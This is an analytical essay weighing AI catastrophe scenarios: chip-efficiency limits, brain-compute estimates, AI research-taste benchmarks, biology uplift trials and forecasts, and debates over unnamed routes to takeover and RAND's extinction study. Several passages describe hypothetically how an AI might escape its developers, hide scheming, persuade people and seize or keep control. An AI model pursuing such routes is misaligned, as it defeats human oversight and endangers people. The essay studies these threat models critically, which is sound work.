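An H100 uses about $7 \times 10^{-13}$ joules for each 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, at room temperature. That comparison overstates the chip's inefficiency, because multiplying two 16-bit numbers erases many bits. If each operation erases 500 bits, the chip uses about half a million times the minimum.

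Chips of the present kind will reach their own limit long before that. Ho and colleagues estimated it by adding up the two largest costs of an operation, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L L N V^2$$

The first term is the energy $Q_S$ of one switch multiplied by the number of switches, $N_T$. Random heat could flip a switch that used only Landauer's minimum energy, causing constant errors, so a reliable switch needs perhaps 10 to 100 times more. Ho and colleagues also allowed for the control circuits around the arithmetic. In the second term, $C_L$ is a wire's capacitance per metre (how much charge it stores at a given voltage), $L$ is the average wire length, $N$ is the number of wires and $V$ is the voltage. Landauer's limit doesn't include the wires, but in the middle of the ranges that Ho and colleagues chose, the wires use about as much energy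 as the transistors.

The central estimate is that efficiency could improve about 200-fold from the H100 before reaching its limit. The inputs are uncertain, and the true figure could easily be five times higher or lower. If efficiency grows by 28% a year, a 200-fold improvement would take about 22 years, until the mid-2040s. A sceptic therefore can't use this limit, or Landauer's more distant one, to dismiss a scenario set in 2030.

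The limit rules out some stories, such as one in which an AI escapes from a data centre by redesigning chips so that everything the centre does fits into a laptop. New Carlisle's hardware can draw about 20 million times as much power as a 50-watt laptop. Improving ordinary chips might cut the power needed by a factor of 200, or perhaps 1,000. The AI would have to get the rest of the saving by using fewer operations, and these calculations don't limit how far it could reduce them.

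The AI could also try a different kind of computer. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that the only way around Landauer's limit is to compute reversibly, so that the inputs can always be worked out from the outputs and nothing is erased. Known physics sets no minimum energy for this. But Ho and colleagues left reversible chips out of their estimate because building them would require substantially redesigning present hardware, so a scenario that depends on these chips must include their development as another link.

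### How much computing a brain needs

In many scenarios, thousands or millions of AIs as capable as people work together. The number a data centre could run depends on how much computing power each one needs, and the human brain is the obvious comparison.

Joseph Carlsmith, who later wrote the six-link argument about power-seeking AI, reviewed the evidence in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count signals between brain cells. Somewhere between $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ cross the brain's connections each second. If imitating each signal takes between 1 and 100 operations, the brain does the equivalent of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second. Another way is to measure how much computing a program needs to do the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scale that up to the whole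 brain.

Under Landauer's limit, the roughly 20 watts the brain runs on can erase at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits a second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations per second than that. Carlsmith thought that $10^{15}$ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than $10^{21}$.

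For a scenario, these differences are enormous. Here is what a million H100s could run at top speed:

| Operations per second for one brain | H100s for each brain | Brains on a million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | 0.01 | 100 million |
| $10^{15}$ | 1 | 1 million |
| $10^{17}$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| $10^{21}$ | 1 million | 1 |

Depending on which estimate of the brain's computing power is used, the same data centre could run as many AIs as a large country has people, or only one. The brain estimate behind Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's argument against transformative AI by 2043 is close to the top of Carlsmith's range. Picking one row and calculating to three decimal places hides most of the uncertainty. It is better to run the scenario with several rows and see whether the outcome changes. For example, if 10,000 AIs would be enough for the plot, it works with every row except the last.

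Even a perfect estimate of the brain's computing power would not settle whether an AI has enough. It would give the amount that is enough with the right software, which perhaps nobody has, and an AI might do the same work with less computing. Chips can also run short of memory before speed becomes the limit. Epoch estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. For skills that AI already has, such as programming, a reader can look up how much work a chip does with a current model instead of relying on brain estimates. Those estimates are still useful for abilities that no AI has yet shown.

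### Faster research on the same chips

Some scenarios avoid all these limits by having AI improve without new hardware. Once AI systems can do AI research, they find better training methods, which produce better AI researchers, which find still better methods. If this works on a fixed number of chips, a shortage of power stations won't slow it much.

The main objection is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Suppose a researcher takes one day to plan and program a test of a new training method, and the test then runs for four days. An AI that does the planning and programming instantly shortens the five days to four. Running a thousand such AIs doesn't help if they all have to wait for the same chips. A company could give experiments more of its hardware, but Epoch estimates that AI's electricity is split roughly equally between training, experiments and serving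 users, so giving everything to experiments would only about triple the electricity available for them.

The counterargument is that a better researcher needs fewer experiments. *TastyBench*, a forum post about measuring this skill, calls it research taste and argues that it lets researchers learn more from the same computing power. A researcher with good taste chooses tests that settle a question, stops those that are failing, and skips those whose results are easy to guess.

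*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill with eight research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and adapting a trained model. In each attempt, a person or an AI model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did the programming. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two try each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

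Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score, Opus 5.5 would typically reach it in about 17. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied widely between tasks. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

If the same advantage held in a company's own research, it would be worth having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments, or about 11 months of growth in the chip supply at the current rate. That would be a real gain, but not an explosive one. However, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and two more doublings would take it to about nine times the experts'. The models have improved less at going beyond an expert's result than at reaching it quickly. The quality of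 their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

The test also left out much of what AI companies do. Jaffe and Sherburn gave everyone the problem, so they didn't measure skill at choosing one worth solving. Experiments ran one at a time on a single chip, while companies run many at once on thousands. Each experiment also received a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four of the tasks, its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison favored the experts because they had seen their scores.

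Neither the 540 AI submissions checked nor the experts' submissions contained a truly new component. The tasks therefore provide little evidence about whether AI or experts would do better when progress depends on a new idea.

Some of the omissions may hide the models' strengths. Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to get the best out of the models, and gave them a far smaller budget than the experts had. They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. The best models closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the most accurate prediction possible. A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to use computing power to run it.

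Jaffe and Sherburn put the trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, to see what would happen if it continued. The share of simulations in which better taste alone makes research speed up faster and faster rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that taste in large-scale research improves as fast as it did on their small tasks, and that the skills they didn't measure keep pace. In a second model, by economists and AI researchers, the improvement could also sustain itself on most estimates, but only if AI directed all the experiments and no research money went to people.

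However well an AI chooses its experiments, someone still has to train the model it designs. If training takes 100 days on all the available chips, a company can make at most three or four new models a year. A scenario in which AI becomes vastly more capable within a week on the same chips therefore requires improvements that work without a long training run, or a training method that uses many times less computation.

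## Biology as a link

In some scenarios, an AI helps people cause an epidemic by giving advice that they could read on a phone, without needing a quantum computer or a huge data centre. The link to check is whether the advice enables them to do laboratory work that they couldn't do otherwise. Researchers use the term *uplift* for the gain in people's performance at a task from access to an AI system. They have both forecast and measured uplift in biology, so we can compare expert opinion about a link with an experiment.

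### A series of hurdles

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, treat the misuse of biology as a series of hurdles between wanting to cause harm and causing it. They ask whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or the few organisations with many.

Their model assumes that an actor's chance of clearing a hurdle rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. It also assumes that powerful actors are rare. Their numbers follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in power reduces the number of actors by the same factor. If $s(x)$ is the chance that an actor of power $x$ clears one hurdle, and the $N$ hurdles are independent and equally hard, the chance of clearing them all is

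$$s(x)^N$$

As a harmless example, suppose 10,000 amateurs and ten studios each try to make a feature film. Each amateur has a 10% chance of clearing any given hurdle, and each studio has a 90% chance.

| Hurdles | Films by amateurs, on average | Films by studios, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |

Even with a thousand amateurs for every studio, studios make nearly every finished film when there are five hurdles, but amateurs make more than nine in ten when there are two. Sandberg and Nelson find the same pattern for biology. If an event happened, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, but weaker actors could quickly overtake them if the number of hurdles fell.

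An AI's effect on such a chain depends partly on how many hurdles it helps with. If it doubled the amateurs' chance of clearing one of the five, they would make 0.2 films on average instead of 0.1. Doubling their chance at all five would raise the average to 3.2.

The AI's effect also depends on which hurdle it lowers. Sandberg and Nelson find that when hurdles differ in difficulty, the hardest one mostly determines who gets through. An amateur who can write and shoot a film but can't get any cinema to show it gains little from help with the script. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) similarly points out that access to biological knowledge is only one part of the chain.

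The model puts every actor on a single scale of power, though an organisation's skill doesn't always match its wealth. It also compares possible culprits without giving the probability that anything happens. To estimate that probability, researchers have mostly asked people for forecasts.

### What experts expected of AI

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. It asked them how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, or about one such epidemic every 330 years.

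The experts then estimated the same risk assuming AI had reached various levels of ability. Their median estimate rose to 1.5%, or one epidemic every 67 years, if an AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it.

The test is hard to pass by guessing. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. With five statements, a random guess has a 1 in 32 chance of being correct. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts with internet access and 15 to 30 minutes per question got about 22% right.

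Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought that AI wouldn't match the top team until after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute checked the model's score with SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks.

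The 1.5% risk estimate applies only if the experts still think the test shows what they assumed it would. Suppose a father believes that anyone who passes the theory part of the driving test is nearly ready for the motorway. If his daughter passes after two evenings with an app, he may decide that she is nearly ready, or that the theory test is less informative than he thought. Similarly, an expert who expected AI to need five more years to pass the test could have been wrong about AI's abilities or about what the test shows.

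The survey also asked about safeguards, but in a different scenario, where AI enabled half of all non-experts to complete a demanding piece of virology. The median expert put the yearly risk there at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards hard to get around and didn't let people freely download their most advanced models, and if the law required companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and orders. These estimates imply that the measures would remove almost nine-tenths of the added risk. The forecast assumes that the measures work, so it isn't evidence of how well any company's current safeguards work.

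### Novices in a laboratory

Early studies of uplift examined plans, not laboratory work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* describes one from 2023 in which three small groups of students without scientific training used AI to plan an attack. The study had no comparison group without AI. In a RAND study the next year, 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and AI wrote plans, some using AI and the internet and others only the internet. The plans made with AI did not score significantly higher.

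In summer 2025 the non-profit Active Site ran a trial with novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, the largest and longest of its kind. It had 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use AI and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

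Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks, three of which formed the core of the trial, stood in for skills that somebody could misuse. The organisers told them what to produce but not how. Participants chose their own materials from a list that included useless ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The judges didn't know who had used AI.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
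|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Finished the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Finished the easiest core task, among people with good attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the first row is a single person, so it is no evidence that AI lowered the success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

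The other results were slightly better for the AI group. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences on individual tasks was statistically significant when Hong and colleagues included all participants. The difference on the easiest core task came closest, with a *P* value of 0.059. (A *P* value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if AI had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the value for that task was 0.025. This is modest evidence, because one low value among several tasks could easily be luck. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner.

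People with AI also got further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. After seeing the data, they combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, with about an 86% probability that AI helped at all.

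A trial in which nine people finish can't reliably detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is still good evidence against a very large uplift from mid-2025 models.

### How forecasters took the news

Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

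| Who forecast | Finish all core tasks with AI | Finish with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists (median) | 40% | 30% |
| Everyone (median) | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists were furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 of them, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

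Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidents. They counted any outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage, a broader definition than in the first survey. AI had already matched the top team of virologists by the time of this survey, yet the median forecast was 0.3%, well below the 1.5% that the earlier experts had predicted if that happened. The two groups differed in make-up, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the test result alarmed people less than the first survey had implied it would.

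Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results of the trial. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

A small change was reasonable, because the trial measured only one link. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine various results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI finished the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. These points lie close to a straight line, which would reach about 0.2% if no novice finished. So about two-thirds of the 0.3% seems to come from sources other than novices, such as accidents or people who already have the skills. This is a rough inference from group medians, and no forecaster stated it, but it fits Sandberg and Nelson's conclusion that the most likely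 culprit is powerful.

### Large gains at a computer

Models from the same period helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and programming tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use several AI models, while others could use only the internet.

Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, roughly three and a half times the original. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds compare successes with failures, so 5% accuracy means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%.

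On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. But AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Nearly 90% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, which is a reason to doubt forecasts that rely on safeguards to reduce the risk.

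The study had only 57 participants. Ten of them did all the written questions, and some had tested AI models before. The gains also disappeared on one long task, where people without AI scored 58% and people with it scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the scientific paper that the task was based on, so there may have been little for AI to add.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) compares the same two kinds of evidence and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

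### Tacit knowledge

The usual explanation for the difference is *tacit knowledge*, the skill that written instructions don't convey. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Making of a Biosafety Officer* credits the term to the philosopher Michael Polanyi. A recipe can tell you to knead dough until it is ready, but you learn what ready feels like by ruining a few loaves or working beside an experienced baker.

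Some of the trial's results fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because videos show the hand movements. People who used AI more did no better on the easiest core task. Between weeks two and eight, the group with AI came to see it as less helpful, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

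However, more than half of the internet-only group managed the easiest core task with no mentor and no AI, although Hong and colleagues had expected it to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. People can also acquire tacit knowledge without an apprenticeship. Revill and Jefferson argue that communications technology has already eroded parts of it, and the popularity of YouTube in the trial supports their argument.

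Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) and call lab inexperience a weak security strategy. They object that the term "tacit knowledge" covers almost any kind of know-how, and think biosecurity professionals may rely on it too much. Their combined laboratory experience of about 60 years makes them well placed to describe what beginners find difficult, but experienced people made the worst forecasts of this trial.

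### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

A new review of the trial's records has weakened the case that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, written with RAND researchers) examines the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI models. It concentrates on one core task, which began with a choice of materials that people could work out entirely at a computer.

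In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials, but many of them had requested a wide selection that happened to include those materials. Only 12 of the 56 completed the task, so it looked as though the other 44 had failed at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used in their last attempt and found that, of the 60 who had requested anything, 27 had used a wrong combination and four had used the right materials with the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plan could have worked, 12 succeeded.

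| How to count | People with a workable plan | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the materials they asked for | 56 | 12 | 21% |
| By what they used in their last attempt | 29 | 12 | 41% |

The AI models had often given wrong advice about the choice. This also helps to explain why finishing this task was the only one of the trial's 22 steps at which the AI group did no better than people with just the internet.

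The 41% may overstate how well everyone else would do. People who got the plan right may have been more careful in general, and some of the 31 who got it wrong would have failed at the bench anyway, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. But even a lower figure would change the outlook. If poor bench skills were the main obstacle, a better model might make little difference, whereas developers can fix wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions better.

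The records also show that the models failed at a part of the job that needed no laboratory, so the contrast isn't simply between computer work and laboratory work. Every novice in the study by Zhang and colleagues started from a well-defined question, whereas participants in the trial had to work out what to ask and often couldn't tell when an answer was wrong.

### Newer models and experienced people

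The trial is now more than a year old. GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the end, and several generations of models have followed. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that the best models could do. After seeing the result, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to finish the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made those forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis, which is a reason to expect somewhat higher figures. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as something for the future.

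The set-up also differed from real life in ways that made the work easier in some respects and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Someone working alone would not have this support. But participants couldn't study at home or ask another person for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks.

Companies are starting to test AI on tasks closer to ordinary laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks that require an AI to interpret raw experimental data. Real laboratory work often produces failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests built from the tidy pictures in scientific papers may leave out. A good score would suggest that AI's laboratory advice is improving, but not that a beginner could follow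 it.

The most serious gap is that published laboratory trials have tested only novices. Hong and colleagues note that an expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so the same AI model may help a trained person more. It could also help less, since an expert already knows much of what the AI would suggest. Experts are the more important group to test under Sandberg and Nelson's model, because capable actors account for most of the danger as long as the chain has many hurdles.

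Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists had used Claude for risky biology and the company blocked them. The cases show that some trained scientists want AI's help with such work, but not how much Claude would have added to what they could already do. Measuring that would take a trial with a comparison group.

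## Whether refuting one scenario lowers the risk

The laboratory trial is a good reason to doubt a scenario in which a chatbot from 2025 turns beginners into capable virologists. Someone who worries about AI can accept the result and reply that the scenario was only an example, because an AI that couldn't do harm through beginners would do it some other way. They can give the same reply about the codebreaking quantum computer and Drexler's machines. If this reply is right, a sceptic could disprove many scenarios without making harm from AI much less likely.

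### The argument from unnamed routes

The argument has four premises:

1. The scenario is an example of how an AI could defeat humanity, and its author never claimed that events would follow it.
2. Many other routes lead to the same outcome.
3. An opponent far more capable than people would find routes that people can't foresee, and would take whichever worked best.
4. Refuting the example closes one route and leaves the others open.

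It follows that the refutation should barely change anyone's estimate of the outcome.

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it is often easier to predict how something will end than how it will get there, since different routes can finish in the same place. Where they could, they included several options at once in the book's story of Sable, a fictional AI, to show that it ends badly whichever option comes true.

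The third premise concerns *superintelligence*, meaning AI that can outthink people at almost everything. According to Kraus's (2025) review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, the book claims that such an AI could find strategies no human can currently anticipate. The book compares humans fighting it to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. *AI can win a conflict against us* uses chess instead. You can predict that the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen will beat you without being able to predict his moves.

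Sotala put the argument in a more general form in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, a book chapter from 2018. An AI might become dangerous by improving itself very quickly, by having just one or two dangerous skills, or because people gradually hand over control. In *Some conceptual highlights from Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala suggests that owners might release an AI to make money or because they trust it, so it would not have to escape. It could even stay officially confined while running a company in practice, if its advice had never been wrong and no manager dared to overrule it.

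Sotala arranges these possibilities in a table and builds scenarios by combining them. The table is less disjunctive than its title suggests, because each scenario needs both a source of capability and a way for the AI to act freely. Disproving one entry rules out only the scenarios that depend on it, but disproving every entry under one heading would rule out all of them.

### Routes that nobody has described

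If a critic refutes the virus, then the nanotechnology, then the robots, and is told each time that the AI would do something else, no result could ever count against the claim. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this complaint about the book, though mainly about its theory of what AIs will want. The paper compares the theory to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. No amount of friendly behaviour would disprove the suspicion, but it is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

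The investor Marc Andreessen goes further and dismisses the whole subject. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument as a list of premises, including that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation and that arguments about extinction from AI lack such hypotheses. The second premise, which the paper marks as implicit, is the one that needs defending, since many steps in these arguments can be tested.

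An untestable claim can still be true. A burglar, for example, may know a way into your house that you have never thought of. But the assertion that "there will be another way" adds no information about burglars, so any confidence in it has to come from other evidence, such as how often burglars have found another way in before.

Researchers could test part of the third premise by blocking the known solutions to a harmless task and seeing how often a capable AI finds another. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is already evidence of this kind for routes that require only thinking. It is much weaker evidence for routes that also need materials, experiments or people's cooperation.

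Those needs are the basis of another objection, that every route has to obey the same physics, so an AI can't escape a limit common to all routes by switching between them. The chess comparison has a similar limit, because Carlsen can't checkmate anyone with only his king, however well he plays. Kraus likewise says that intelligence is not the same as power. An AI might need a long time to develop new weapons, and might also face billions of other capable AI agents that didn't want it to take over.

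*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes up this objection. Its *Resources for Chapter 6* lists, among the questions the chapter covers, whether its authors are imagining technology that would break the laws of physics. According to Kraus, they think a superintelligence could save time by relying on simulations, extracting more from existing data, and using its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that the gains could be very large but doubts that they would make something like self-copying microscopic factories easy, especially for an AI only moderately cleverer than people. However, the limits that all routes share tend to rule out little, since no law of physics prevents an AI from, for example, persuading a general.

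Listing many routes to disaster can also inflate an estimate of the total risk, just as listing many stages can deflate one. People who call the case for disaster "disjunctive" seldom add up the probabilities, and leave the listener to assume that so many routes must make the total risk large. But ten routes that each have a one-in-a-million chance add up to only one in 100,000. Routes can also overlap. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage over humans and notes that they are not mutually exclusive. An AI that had slowly gained a great deal of power might then find a way to become far more powerful suddenly. Adding the probabilities of the slow and sudden routes would count that future twice.

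### When a refutation should change the estimate

The effect depends on how many routes need the link that failed. Suppose an outcome requires one shared link with probability $s$, and after that any one of $n$ routes, each with probability $r$ and independent of the others once the shared link holds. Then

$$P(\text{outcome}) = s\,[1 - (1 - r)^n]$$

If the shared link has probability $s = 0.5$ and each of the four routes has probability 0.3, the probability of the outcome is 0.38. Completely refuting one route lowers this only to 0.33, while evidence that halves the probability of the shared link lowers the outcome's probability to 0.19.

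Here is how that applies to the claim that an AI will take power from humans:

| Suppose a sceptic shows that | What this closes | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can build Drexler's diamond machines | The routes that use them | Small |
| No AI can escape from its developer's computers | Routes that begin with an escape, but owners could still release it | Moderate |
| No AI can plan for months without people noticing | Most deliberate takeovers, but not a gradual handover | Large |
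| AI will never plan or persuade as well as people do | Nearly all takeovers | Very large |

Showing that AI can't become as capable as people would still leave some dangers in place. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides extinction scenarios into those where AI causes disaster through accident or misuse and those where it pursues goals of its own. The first kind doesn't have to assume that AI is at least as capable as people, though the second typically does.

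AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* also describes two routes to catastrophe. Superhuman AI with bad goals might destroy humanity rapidly, through powerful technology or clever strategy, or it might gain control of the future by slowly accumulating money and influence. Either route would be enough, so doubts about self-copying machines weaken the case for the fast route but not the slow one. Evidence that such AI rarely has bad goals would weaken the case for both.

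The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies three explicit premises in the book's argument: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The story of Sable mainly illustrates the first, so refuting the story weakens one illustration of one premise. Refuting any of the three premises would defeat the argument itself.

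A refutation may also be evidence about routes it doesn't address. Yudkowsky and Soares describe their route as arbitrary. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that nine in ten such routes would work and a 50% chance that only one in ten would. If you pick one at random and it fails, the chance that nine in ten work drops from 50% to 10%. So calling the example arbitrary makes its failure more informative about the other routes. Its failure would be more informative still if Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen it as the most convincing route they could find.

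But an AI wouldn't have to pick a route at random. If there are twenty routes and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of being workable, there is an 88% chance that at least one is. An AI that could identify a workable route in advance would need only that one, whereas having to find it by trial and error would probably mean failing first and alerting people. The argument from unnamed routes therefore depends on how well the AI can predict what will work, which is easier to study than the unnamed routes.

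The same reasoning helps with choosing defences. Kraus points out that people could strengthen every obstacle Sable overcomes. Better security at biology laboratories would obstruct one route. Having other AI models check an AI's messages and outputs for signs of scheming would obstruct any route that requires the AI to scheme in secret, including routes nobody has thought of.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

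In May 2025 the RAND Corporation published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined several routes to extinction together. Vermeer (2025), the physical scientist who proposed the study, summarises it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

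A sceptic usually has to refute one scenario after another, but a single good scenario would have refuted RAND's hypothesis. The team asked only whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try. That standard is demanding because a disaster that killed 9,999 people in every 10,000 would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the human population.

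| Threat | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not an extinction threat, even if an AI launched every weapon in the world | Some people would survive |
| Pathogens | A plausible extinction threat | Isolated communities would be the main obstacle |
| Faster climate change of the present kind | Not an extinction threat | People would move to places that were still habitable |
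| Deliberate heating of the planet on an industrial scale | Possible in principle | An AI would have to organise it and evade international monitoring |

The team concluded that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI, though not impossible. It had described two routes that it couldn't rule out, so the hypothesis holds only because it includes the word "conclusively". A scenario that depends on how billions of people respond can hardly ever be conclusive. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on the subject, similarly concludes that extinction in general may seem unlikely but can't be ruled out.

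RAND also identified four things that an AI would need:

1. an objective of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
4. the ability to keep going without humans to support it.

According to Vermeer, an AI that lacked any of the four would fail, and none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He thinks it plausible that somebody will build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

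These requirements are more useful than the verdicts for judging routes that RAND didn't examine, because those routes may have some of the same requirements. For instance, strong evidence that no AI could keep power stations and factories running without human workers would count against every route in the table, and probably against many others.

The first requirement, that the AI has an objective of extinction, is the most doubtful. In RAND's scenarios, the AI has to deliberately complete the extinction, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to die as a side effect of the AI pursuing something else. In their scenario, an AI called Sable covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels for its own purposes. An AI that could do that could cause extinction without aiming to. A person could also give an AI that objective, as in the misuse scenarios.

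### Losing control without losing many lives

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied that the study's standard was too demanding. People who seize power rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. When German aircraft bombed Rotterdam in 1940, they killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. If an AI gained control of humanity in a similar way, it would have no reason to hurry and could cause extinction later by any method.

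The Observatory also objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. It added that three people had tried to guess the plans of something much smarter than themselves. This is the argument from unnamed routes again, and one reader asked for a concrete example of a strategy that RAND had missed. The point about control is better because it names a route that people can examine.

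Rotterdam shows that a small number of deaths can be enough to make a country surrender, but not that the conqueror can keep what it has won. German troops were already fighting in the Netherlands when the bombs fell, and five years later Germany had lost the country to outside armies. An AI that controlled the whole world would face no outside army, but it would still have to keep control against billions of people, and perhaps other AI systems, for as long as its plan took. So for this route to succeed, the AI must gain control, keep it permanently, and then end humanity or let it die out.

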